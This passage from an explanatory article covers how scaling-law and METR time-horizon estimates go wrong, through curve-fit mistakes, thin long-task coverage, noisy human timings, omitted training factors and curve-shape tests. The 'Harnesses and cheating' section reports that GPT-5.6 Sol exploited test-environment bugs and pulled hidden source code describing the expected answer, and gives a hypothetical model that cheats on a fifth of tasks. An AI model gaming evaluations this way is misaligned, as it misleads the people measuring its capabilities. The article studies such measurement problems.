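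A mistake in METR's fit had a similar effect until March 2026. The software added a penalty on β², which made all the curves somewhat too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend look steeper. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. More runs would not have revealed the error, because every run went through the same fit.

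METR also fitted other reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, and the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted unseen groups of tasks used the same slope, β, for all models, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

### Too few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, and then attempts. These intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. In 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range, as *how to game the metr plot* points out. The larger task suite of January 2026 lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

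Later models became too capable for this suite as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that measuring a model well requires some tasks it can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so both upper bounds depend on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

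Opus 4.6 shows why the expected noise matters when judging whether a deviation is real. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. At the 196-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026 for the trend since 2019, its expected horizon was 6.9 hours. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is 0.8 doublings higher. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 1.2 doublings below its estimate, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 doublings on that side. The deviation is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and including the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate would make it smaller.

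This calculation is somewhat too cautious for comparing the two models, because they did the same tasks, so the luck of which tasks METR included affected both. Comparing their results task by task would be a better test of whether Opus 4.6 is better. But it couldn't confirm the size of the gap in hours, which depends on a handful of long tasks. When METR removed the public tasks from the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7.2 hours, mostly because of the five tasks in the research-engineering benchmark RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

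### Errors in the human times

The horizon also depends on how long tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true value. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks.

These errors widen the interval and also inflate the horizons of models near the top of the suite, because the tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to have times that are too high. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task times, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7.6 hours. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5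 hardly changed, so the noise may exaggerate recent progress.

METR averages only successful human attempts, which biases its time horizons downward because people who fail a task would often have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

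In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's human sample is very small and biased, but he goes too far in concluding that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about where AI is heading. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the trend's slope unchanged. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

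### Harnesses and cheating

When METR switched to a new harness, it ran five models on the same tasks with both versions. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Task-by-task comparisons showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old harness. But on the larger suite, o3's horizon was nearly the same with both harnesses, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that most of the changes in its estimates came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little from the harness.

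The scoring rule can matter much more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Evaluators can count such runs as failures, count them as successes or discard them, and they can't determine which is right by repeating the test.

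Suppose a model solves 40% of ten-hour tasks honestly, fails 40% and cheats on 20%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 5, 10 and 20 hours. This range spans two doublings of the trend, so anyone claiming that such a model is ahead of or behind schedule has to specify the scoring rule and apply it to earlier models too. Even then, the prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

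### The November 2026 update

According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information, METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new, longer tasks in METR's suite reduce the problem of the missing upper bound, but they also change what the horizon measures. The previous expansion lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. An analyst should therefore compare a model tested on the new suite only with older models that METR has retested on it.

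Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that help show whether the horizons measure what they are meant to, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks. A narrow interval can't establish that they do, because it covers only the variation that the model of the data allows for. A month later, the post by Kinniment and colleagues included appendices on diagnostics for the time horizon and on the modelling behind a new index, the MCI.

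The update also includes work that a program can't score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged evaluations designed by AI models and found none useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar". Human judgment adds another source of error, which METR could estimate by having several people rate the same work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

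Results from real work suggest that the horizon has a large shared bias when people read it as a measure of all research tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should succeed on about 76% of six-hour tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents had a 35% success rate in October on its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, so they aren't directly comparable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's internal results at 80% success, and 41 times longer than those from Google's. He notes that experts may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

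## Looking for factors the curve leaves out

If noise is too small to explain a residual, the new system may differ from the older ones in something other than scale. A scaling law has one or two inputs, but developers make hundreds of choices about a model's data, training and testing. Leaving these choices out of the curve does little harm if they stay the same across systems. If they vary, the harm depends mostly on whether they vary with scale.

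### How a missing factor distorts the fit

Suppose the true relation is

y = c + b·x + g·z + noise

Here x is the logarithm of compute, z is a factor that the curve leaves out, and g is its effect on the result y. If z is unrelated to compute, it only adds scatter around the line. But if z rises by d on average for each unit of x, an analyst who fits y to x alone gets a slope of about b + g·d instead of b. Statisticians call the extra g·d omitted-variable bias. Adding more models that follow the same pattern doesn't reduce it.

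For example, an analyst might have results from five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. With everything else equal, the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible loss) is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, and there is no noise. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of reducible loss and compute, then forecasts the loss of a model with 100 times the compute of the largest one.

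| What varies besides compute | Fitted exponent | Residuals in reducible loss | Result of the forecast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 | None | On the line |
| Better data cuts the middle model's reducible loss by 10% | 0.150 | That model 8% below the line, the others 2% above | 2% above the line |
| Better data cuts it by a further 10% at each step, then stops improving | 0.196 | None | 23% above the line |
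| A bad setting raises it by 40% for the smallest model, and by half as much at each further step | 0.183 | Above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, by up to 5% | 19% above the line |

When the data improve steadily, the line fits all five models perfectly, so the residuals can't reveal the problem. The forecast fails only once the improvement stops, and scaling itself then appears to have slowed down. Time trends are especially prone to this error because they combine many improvements. When a bad setting mainly hurts small models, the residuals do show a bend, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a sign that the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

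### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-studied case of missing factors concerns how large a model should be for a given compute budget C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 from their three methods. This is why the first group recommended putting extra compute mostly into larger models and the second recommended splitting it equally between model size and data.

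Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's slow learning-rate decay (the shrinking of the training steps), but they never showed that it changes the exponent.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by approximating Kaplan's setup and then correcting it step by step. They did more than 900 training runs on two text datasets, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

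| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser as well, but with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are well above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. Kaplan's team lowered it to 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved (a batch is the text a model processes in one training step).

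The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their parameter count, along with the table that represents the input tokens, because this gave cleaner curves of loss against model size. But the last layer held 94% of the parameters Porian and colleagues counted in their smallest model, and only 8% in their largest. Leaving out a share of the parameters that shrinks with scale inflates the exponent relating the best model size to compute. If compute rises 100-fold and the best size rises tenfold, the true exponent is 0.5. But if the count misses 80% of the smaller model and 20% of the larger one, the size appears to rise 40-fold and the compute 400-fold, which gives an exponent of log 40/log 400, or 0.62.

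Warmup is the early phase of training, when the steps grow to their full size. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, the best run was about that long or shorter, so at small budgets they needed extra data just to get through the warmup. This no longer mattered at larger budgets, so the best amount of data grew slowly and the best model size grew fast as the budget increased. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

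Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which was Hoffmann's explanation, changed the exponent by only 0.03 but lowered the loss substantially, even at the larger scales. A factor can therefore affect the loss a lot while barely changing the exponent.

Tuning the optimiser had a larger effect. Kaplan's batches of about half a million tokens left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting called β₂ separately for each model size. They used no learning-rate decay, so their results should be compared with the runs that corrected only the last layer and the warmup. Compared with those runs, tuning lowered the exponent by about 0.1, to roughly 0.5.

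Some of these errors offset one another. The long warmup and the poor tuning each raised the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats, while leaving out the last layer understated their compute. The first and last setups in the table give nearly the same curve on a plot of loss against compute, so someone who looked only at that plot would have had no reason to distrust the advice about model size.

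### A second explanation from parameter counting

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They started from Hoffmann's loss law and asked what exponent Kaplan's way of counting would have produced. From Hoffmann's list of models they estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings, the parameters that represent tokens and their positions. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up half of the total. The best N is then no longer a power law in compute, but a straight line on log-log axes still fits over a limited range. Over Kaplan's range of model sizes, its slope is 0.74 with Hoffmann's published parameters and 0.78 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

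Pearce and Song then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both exponents came from the same runs, so the counting alone caused the difference. The same kind of analysis largely explains a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057, and Hoffmann's law implies 0.155 to 0.178. When Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's counting and model sizes and used his formula, which has no irreducible loss, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

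Both papers find that counting was the largest error and that learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent, but they disagree about warmup. Pearce and Song raise the exponent from 0.50 to 0.73 or slightly higher by changing the count alone, which leaves no gap to attribute to warmup. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, changing the count moved the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and changing the warmup moved it by another 0.10. The papers differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues were mainly explaining the raw 0.88. But Porian and colleagues also came close to the adjusted figure, getting 0.717, when they tuned the optimiser and kept both the undercount and the long warmup.

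The experimental breakdown is probably more reliable, since it used about 1,000 times more compute than the tiny models did. But Porian and colleagues made their corrections in one particular order, and in another order each correction might have accounted for a different share of the effect. They also note that all of these errors may shrink with scale, because the last layer becomes a tiny share of the model and a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a long run. The errors therefore had the most effect on the small runs that people use to make forecasts.

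### Candidate factors in today's systems

Public comparisons of current models leave out many more factors than Kaplan's experiments did, because the models come from different companies, which often disclose little about how they trained them.

| Factor | Effect on the residual | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture and quality | Helps some benchmarks and can hurt others | Benchmarks close to the added data and far from it |
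| Contamination (test items in the training data) | Raises scores on the leaked items | Old items and items written after training |
| Learning-rate schedule and other training settings | A poor choice raises the loss, often most in small models | The same model with tuned settings |
| Post-training (further training after the main run) | Raises scores with little change in recorded compute | The base model and the finished one |
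| Inference compute (spent while answering) | Raises scores where longer reasoning helps | One model at several budgets |
| Tools and scaffolding (the software around the model) | Raises scores on long practical tasks | Several models with the same software |
| Developer | Combines all of a company's habits | Several models from one company |

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, estimated how much data and architecture matter. They collected 92 open models without post-training, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They predicted benchmark scores from parameters and tokens alone, and again with extra information such as the share of code in the training data. The extra information reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On the programming test HumanEval, the error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points.

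The share of code in the training data was among the most useful features to add. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code tended to do better at programming and worse at language tasks, and 15–25% looked like a good compromise. The added features improved predictions modestly, and the improvement may be smaller on new models, because Liu and colleagues chose the features by how much they reduced the error on the same 92 models.

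Differences between developers look much larger. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these use while answering. Their equation for scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro is

log-odds of the score = constant + β · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

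The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The estimate of β was 0.79, so a developer whose models score 0.79 higher in log-odds than others with equal compute does as well as if it had used ten times the compute. An effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/β). For Microsoft, e was 1.41 relative to small developers, equivalent to about 60 times the compute. For DeepSeek, it was 0.28, equivalent to 2.3 times. Progress shared by the whole industry over the period was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute.

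Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer 14%, while 47% remained unexplained. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th. Large residuals are therefore normal in data like these, and accounting for the developer removes only part of them.

The compute factors are uncertain because β depends on the sample. Among the major developers, β was 1.10 for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half. An effect of 0.7 in log-odds corresponds to a compute factor of about 4 with the first slope and 31 with the second.

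### Testing a candidate without retraining

The simplest test is to plot the residuals against each candidate factor. If models with more code in their training data all lie above the curve, the data mixture is a plausible cause. But this plot can miss a factor that changes with scale, because the fitted slope has absorbed its effect, as it did when the data improved at every step in the invented example. To check for such a factor, the analyst predicts it from scale and plots the residuals against the part that scale doesn't predict. If scale predicts nearly all of the factor, the analyst can't separate their effects with this data.

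A more formal method is to add the factor to the equation as a covariate (an extra input), which can shift the whole curve or change its slope. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope for compute had changed over time and found no statistically significant difference. However, their 95% interval for the slope in the latest period runs from about a third below the first period's slope to more than 80% above it, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

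Covariates that move together can make a fit's predictions unreliable even when the equation includes them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines fits to runs in which tokens and parameters rise in a fixed ratio. When such fits were used to predict runs with other ratios, the typical error of Hoffmann's formula was 0.24, five times what the fit's own uncertainty suggested. The fits looked precise because their data included no runs at other ratios that could have revealed the error.

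If nobody knows what sets a family of models apart, the analyst can give each family its own constant, called a fixed effect, as Mertens and colleagues did for developers. The slope for compute then comes only from comparing models within a family. This removes any influence that is the same for the whole family, but not one that changes with model size, such as better training data for each larger model.

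Fixed effects are also imprecise for families with few models or a narrow range of sizes. OpenAI's models were all in the larger half of the major developers' sample. Its estimated compute factor was about 10, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to about 550 at the estimated slope.

A common remedy is to use random effects, which pull each family's constant towards the average of all families. This extends the earlier formula for shrinking a single residual. The average residual of a family of n models is multiplied by nτ²/(nτ² + σ²), where τ is now the standard deviation between families and σ is the scatter within them. When τ and σ are equal, half of the residual remains for a single model and 80% of the average residual remains for a family of four.

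Whatever the method, the improved equation should predict families that were not used to fit it. A random split is too easy a test because it can put models from the same family in both the fitting and test data, so the equation can do well just by capturing what those models share. The analyst should leave out each family in turn, choose the covariates again each time, and check whether they still reduce the error. This test can't be applied to a developer effect, because the equation has no value for a developer whose models were not in the fit. Such an effect can only describe differences among developers already in the data.

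### Why only a rerun settles the cause

Even a covariate that predicts the scores of new model families well may not be the cause of the deviations. Developers who filter their data carefully may also tune their training carefully, so data quality could predict good scores even if only the tuning improved them. Adding tuning to the equation helps only if someone recorded it, and other unrecorded habits may also matter. In a controlled rerun, the researcher changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. With enough replicates to rule out noise, the researcher can attribute any remaining difference to that change.

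Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely confirmed what they had inferred about code. They had also found that models trained on a higher share of web text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The new runs supported this less clearly, because the loss was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%.

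A rerun establishes a factor's effect only at the scale and in the setup tested. In the warmup experiments, for example, a correction that greatly helped small models did little for larger ones. Repeating a frontier model's main training run is usually too expensive, but evaluators can cheaply rerun a finished model with different tools or a different inference budget, so they should check those factors first.

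Without a rerun, an analyst can easily explain any residual after the fact. A covariate that marks only the surprising model, such as "uses the new training method", reduces that model's residual to exactly zero whether or not the method did anything. Trying many factors also risks finding a match by chance, just as checking many benchmarks does. With ten models and 20 factors unrelated to performance, the best factor will typically explain about 45% of the variation. It helps to name the factor and the direction of its effect before looking at the residuals, and then to test it on other models.

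DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 for the best model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed the high value to the quality of that dataset. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset, which makes that explanation less likely. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, but nobody has tested this by rerunning them without repeated text.

The residual for GPT-4.5 has several possible explanations. GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the equation of Mertens and colleagues, which also includes period and developer effects, predicts a gain of about 3.9 in log-odds between the two. The actual gain was 2.5. They attribute the shortfall of 1.4 to the individual models, with GPT-4.5 less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. But they relied on unofficial compute estimates for large proprietary models,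 and an estimate ten times too high would account for 0.8 of the shortfall. The slope may also be too steep at this scale. With the slope of 0.47 from the larger models, the extra compute contributes 1.7 instead of 2.9, which removes most of the shortfall without any missing factor.

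## Testing whether the curve has the wrong shape

If the residuals still bend after researchers have trained every model with the same recipe and checked for missing factors, the formula itself may be wrong. A wrong formula leaves a pattern in the residuals that training with more seeds makes easier to see but doesn't remove.

The pattern of deviations gives a hint about what is wrong with the fitted curve. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line on log-log axes. If the losses flatten towards a floor, they lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. If they fall faster and faster, they lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle. A formula with more parameters can fit these simple bends, so the remaining deviations change sign more often and are harder to tell from noise by eye.

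### The lack-of-fit test

The lack-of-fit F test compares two estimates of the noise. The first comes from the spread of runs at the same scale around their own average. These runs differ only by noise, so this estimate doesn't depend on the fitted curve. The second comes from the distance between those averages and the curve, which includes both noise and any error from the curve having the wrong shape. If the shape is right, the two estimates should be about equal.

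Suppose a laboratory trains models at six scales with three seeds each and fits a three-parameter curve. The average losses at the six scales differ from the curve by −0.012, +0.016, +0.010, −0.010, −0.016 and +0.012 nats. The squares of these differences sum to 0.0010. Multiplying by three, because each average covers three runs, gives a misfit sum of squares of 0.0030. The squared differences between the individual runs and the average at their scale sum to 0.0024.

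The analyst divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains. Subtracting the three parameters from the six averages gives 3 degrees of freedom, and subtracting the six averages from the 18 runs gives 12.

F = (0.0030/3)/(0.0024/12) = 0.0010/0.0002 = 5.0

If the formula were right, F would usually be near 1 and would exceed 3.49 only 5% of the time. An F of 5.0 has a p-value of about 0.02, so the formula is probably wrong. None of the six averages would have looked suspicious alone, because even the largest miss is only twice the standard error of 0.008 nats. If the averages missed by the same amounts with 12 seeds per scale, F would be 20.

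The test is exact only if the noise is normal and equally large at every scale, and the formula is linear in its parameters. A power law with a floor isn't linear, because one of its parameters is an exponent, so the test is only approximate. The approximation is usually good, but it is worse when the data barely determine some of the parameters, as often happens with the irreducible loss and the exponent. An analyst can check it by generating artificial datasets from the fitted curve with the measured noise, repeating the fits and the test on each one, and counting how often F exceeds 5.0.

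The replicates also have to be separate training runs, because retesting a finished model would make the denominator too small and F too large.

A large F doesn't show why the curve misses. Poor tuning at some scales, such as Kaplan's long warmup for small models, can produce a large F. So can an abrupt break, which has its own tests.

### Four candidate curves

If the test rejects a formula, the analyst needs a better one. These are common choices for a loss or error rate y at scale x:

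| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Shape on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | y = b·x^(−c) | 2 | A straight line |
| Power law with a floor | y = a + b·x^(−c) | 3 | Falls steadily, then flattens towards a |
| Sigmoid | y = a + (g − a)/(1 + (x/m)^s) | 4 | Flat at guessing level g, falls around scale m, flattens towards a |
| Smoothly broken power law with one break | y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | 6 | Two nearly straight segments joined by a bend, then flattens towards a |

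Leaving out the floor can be a serious error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that dropping it from a fit to six Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. But a floor can only make a curve flatter. If losses fall faster at larger scales, the best fit sets the floor to zero and the deviations remain.

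The smoothly broken power law can bend either way. Astrophysicists already used it when Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, applied it to neural networks. With n breaks, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying together one factor for each break, from i = 1 to n. The constant a is the value that y approaches at very large scale. The constant b sets the height of the first segment, and c₀ sets its slope. Each break is centred on the scale dᵢ. When x is far below dᵢ, the ratio (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1 and the break has no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 hardly matters and the factor is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which makes the curve steeper by cᵢ.

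The last constant, fᵢ, sets how sharp the break is. The middle 80% of the change in slope is spread over an 81-fold increase in x when fᵢ = 1, but only a 1.6-fold increase when fᵢ = 0.1. A negative cᵢ makes the curve flatter or makes it rise. With two breaks, the formula can therefore describe double descent, where results get worse for a while as scale increases and then improve again.

The other three curves are special cases of the broken power law. Without a break, it is a power law with a floor, or a pure power law if a is also zero. With one break, it is the sigmoid when c₀ = 0 and c₁f₁ = 1. The best broken power law therefore fits any data at least as closely as the best of the simpler curves, so a closer fit doesn't show that the extra bend is real.

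### Does the broken power law forecast better?

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken power law by fitting it to smaller-scale results and predicting larger-scale ones. They used a public benchmark that records how errors fall as training data grow. They compared it with the pure power law, the power law with a floor, a shifted power law and a generalised sigmoid. The broken power law gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 10 image tasks or two language tasks.

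The gains were uneven. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the broken power law was best on 15 of 18 tasks, and in one case its typical error was about 0.5%, compared with 3% for the next best formula. On the smaller Caltech101 image set, it was best on only 8 of 18, and in one case its error was about 20%, compared with 8% for the pure power law. The results for the other formulas came from the team that built the benchmark, so differences in how the two teams fitted their curves may explain part of the gap.

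A formula with enough extra parameters can fit any bend, and Caballero and colleagues agree that theirs can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. They defend it on the grounds that it usually needed few breaks and also predicted points it hadn't been fitted to. This is a good defense, because a formula that had only fitted the noise in the smaller results should have predicted the larger ones badly.

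However, the reply applies mainly to breaks that the data already cover. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included results up to at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 seeds. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data up to about 415. Measuring the earlier points more precisely wouldn't have revealed a sharp break later in the curve.

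### Scoring curves with AICc and BIC

Analysts often choose between curves by scoring how closely each one fits and subtracting something for every parameter. The two usual scores are the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For n data points, k fitted parameters and a sum of squared residuals S, they are

AICc = n·ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

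BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n

Lower values of AICc and BIC are better. In both, the first term falls as the fit gets closer, and the remaining terms penalise extra parameters. AICc estimates how well a curve would predict new data of the same kind, with a correction for small samples. BIC approximates how probable each formula is given the data. With at least eight data points, its penalty per parameter is larger than the uncorrected Akaike penalty of 2.

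In the example with 18 runs, the total S for the three-parameter curve is 0.0030 + 0.0024 = 0.0054. If a broken power law with six parameters passes through all six averages, S falls to 0.0024. The first term then improves by 14.6, while the penalty rises by 11.9 under AICc and 8.7 under BIC, so the larger formula scores better on both. But a curve with as many parameters as scales can often pass through every average even if its shape is wrong, and it leaves no degrees of freedom for a lack-of-fit test. The laboratory needs results at a seventh scale to test the curve's shape.

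### Materials science: four curves and seven dataset sizes

AICc decided the main result of Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using a dataset of about 200,000 calculated examples. They trained three versions of the network on seven dataset sizes, doubling from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, with three seeds each. They then averaged the losses over the seeds and fitted four curves to the seven averages. These are the AICc values:

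| Curve | Parameters | Two-body network, version 1 | Two-body network, version 2 | Three-body network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 2 | −36.2 | −34.9 | −39.9 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | −29.2 | −27.9 | −32.9 |
| Broken power law, fixed height | 3 | −57.7 | −44.9 | −57.7 |
| Broken power law, adjustable height | 4 | −49.9 | −38.7 | −48.5 |

Adding a floor raises AICc by 7.0 for every network, which is exactly the penalty for a third parameter when there are seven points. The floor therefore did nothing for the fit, as expected if losses fall faster with more data. The broken power law fits much better. For the first network, the values imply a typical miss of 0.006, compared with 0.046 for the pure power law. (This assumes the standard formula above. The version printed in the paper can't give negative values for errors this small.)

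The evidence for a bend is strong, but the details depend on the method. With seven points, BIC has a much smaller penalty than AICc, and using it would select the curve with adjustable height for all three networks. Großmann and colleagues chose a curve with a fixed height, which forces its two straight segments to meet at a loss of exactly 1, so the units of the loss affect where the break appears.

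They report that the slope rises from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42, with a breakpoint between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials. But their formula fixes the sharpness at f = 1, which spreads most of the change over an 81-fold range, while their datasets span only a 64-fold range. All three fitted curves have a slope of about 0.35 at the largest dataset, so the higher slopes are extrapolations. The fit used all seven dataset sizes, leaving no larger dataset to test those extrapolations.

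The bend also depends on network size. The results above are for networks with about 10 million parameters. When Großmann and colleagues varied both network size and the number of materials, the smallest networks improved little beyond about 40,000 materials, networks with about 1 million parameters followed a simple power law, and larger networks showed the bend again. An analyst who saw only one of these groups could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

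They also fitted curves to the loss as the networks grew, with the amount of data fixed. A power law with a floor fit best for two of the three networks. A broken power law scored slightly better for the third (−56.1 versus −54.7), but they used the power law with a floor for all three to keep the comparison consistent. This choice is reasonable because analysts usually treat a difference of less than 2 as close to a tie.

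### Why a good fit says little about larger scales

AICc and BIC judge a curve only where there are data. Two formulas can agree there and diverge soon afterwards. For example, suppose the odds that a model answers a question correctly start at 0.02 and double with every tenfold increase in compute, so that its score follows a sigmoid. An analyst sees the first three models and fits a power law instead:

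| Compute | Score on the sigmoid | Score on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 106% |

On the first three models, the curves differ by less than 0.04 percentage points. Even on the fourth, separating them by two standard errors would require a test of about 13,000 questions. But a score can't exceed 100%, which rules out the power law in the long run regardless of its AICc.

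Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a flat stretch is just as ambiguous, because the curve may have reached its floor or may be on a plateau before a sharp fall. They trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves, some with up to three breaks, to predict a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. But they did not train it to predict a new break in a curve that was already falling, because almost anything could happen next. Its ranges therefore leave out much of the uncertainty about breaks beyond the data.

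The most direct test is to fit the curve without the largest runs and then predict their results. The analyst should choose the formula beforehand to avoid a lucky match, and then compare the prediction error with the prediction interval. Repeating the test with different cut-offs shows whether the formula predicts well in general or succeeded only once. Passing the test at ten times the fitted scale is only weak evidence that the formula will hold at a thousand times that scale.

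### Reanalysing the Chinchilla data

Barkeshli and colleagues also tested on held-out runs. They randomly split the 240 Chinchilla runs from Besiroglu and colleagues' main refit, using 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. They compared the Hoffmann formula with two flexible methods that assume no particular law: a small neural network, and kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on similar runs. On average over 20 such splits, the flexible methods nearly halved the mean squared error on the test runs.

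This suggests that the Hoffmann formula misses some real structure. Barkeshli and colleagues found a likely reason when they fitted a separate curve to each model size. The exponent for training data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from some outliers, whereas the Hoffmann formula uses the same exponent for every size. The separate curves reduced the mean squared error from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, though this is less impressive because the separate curves have many more parameters.

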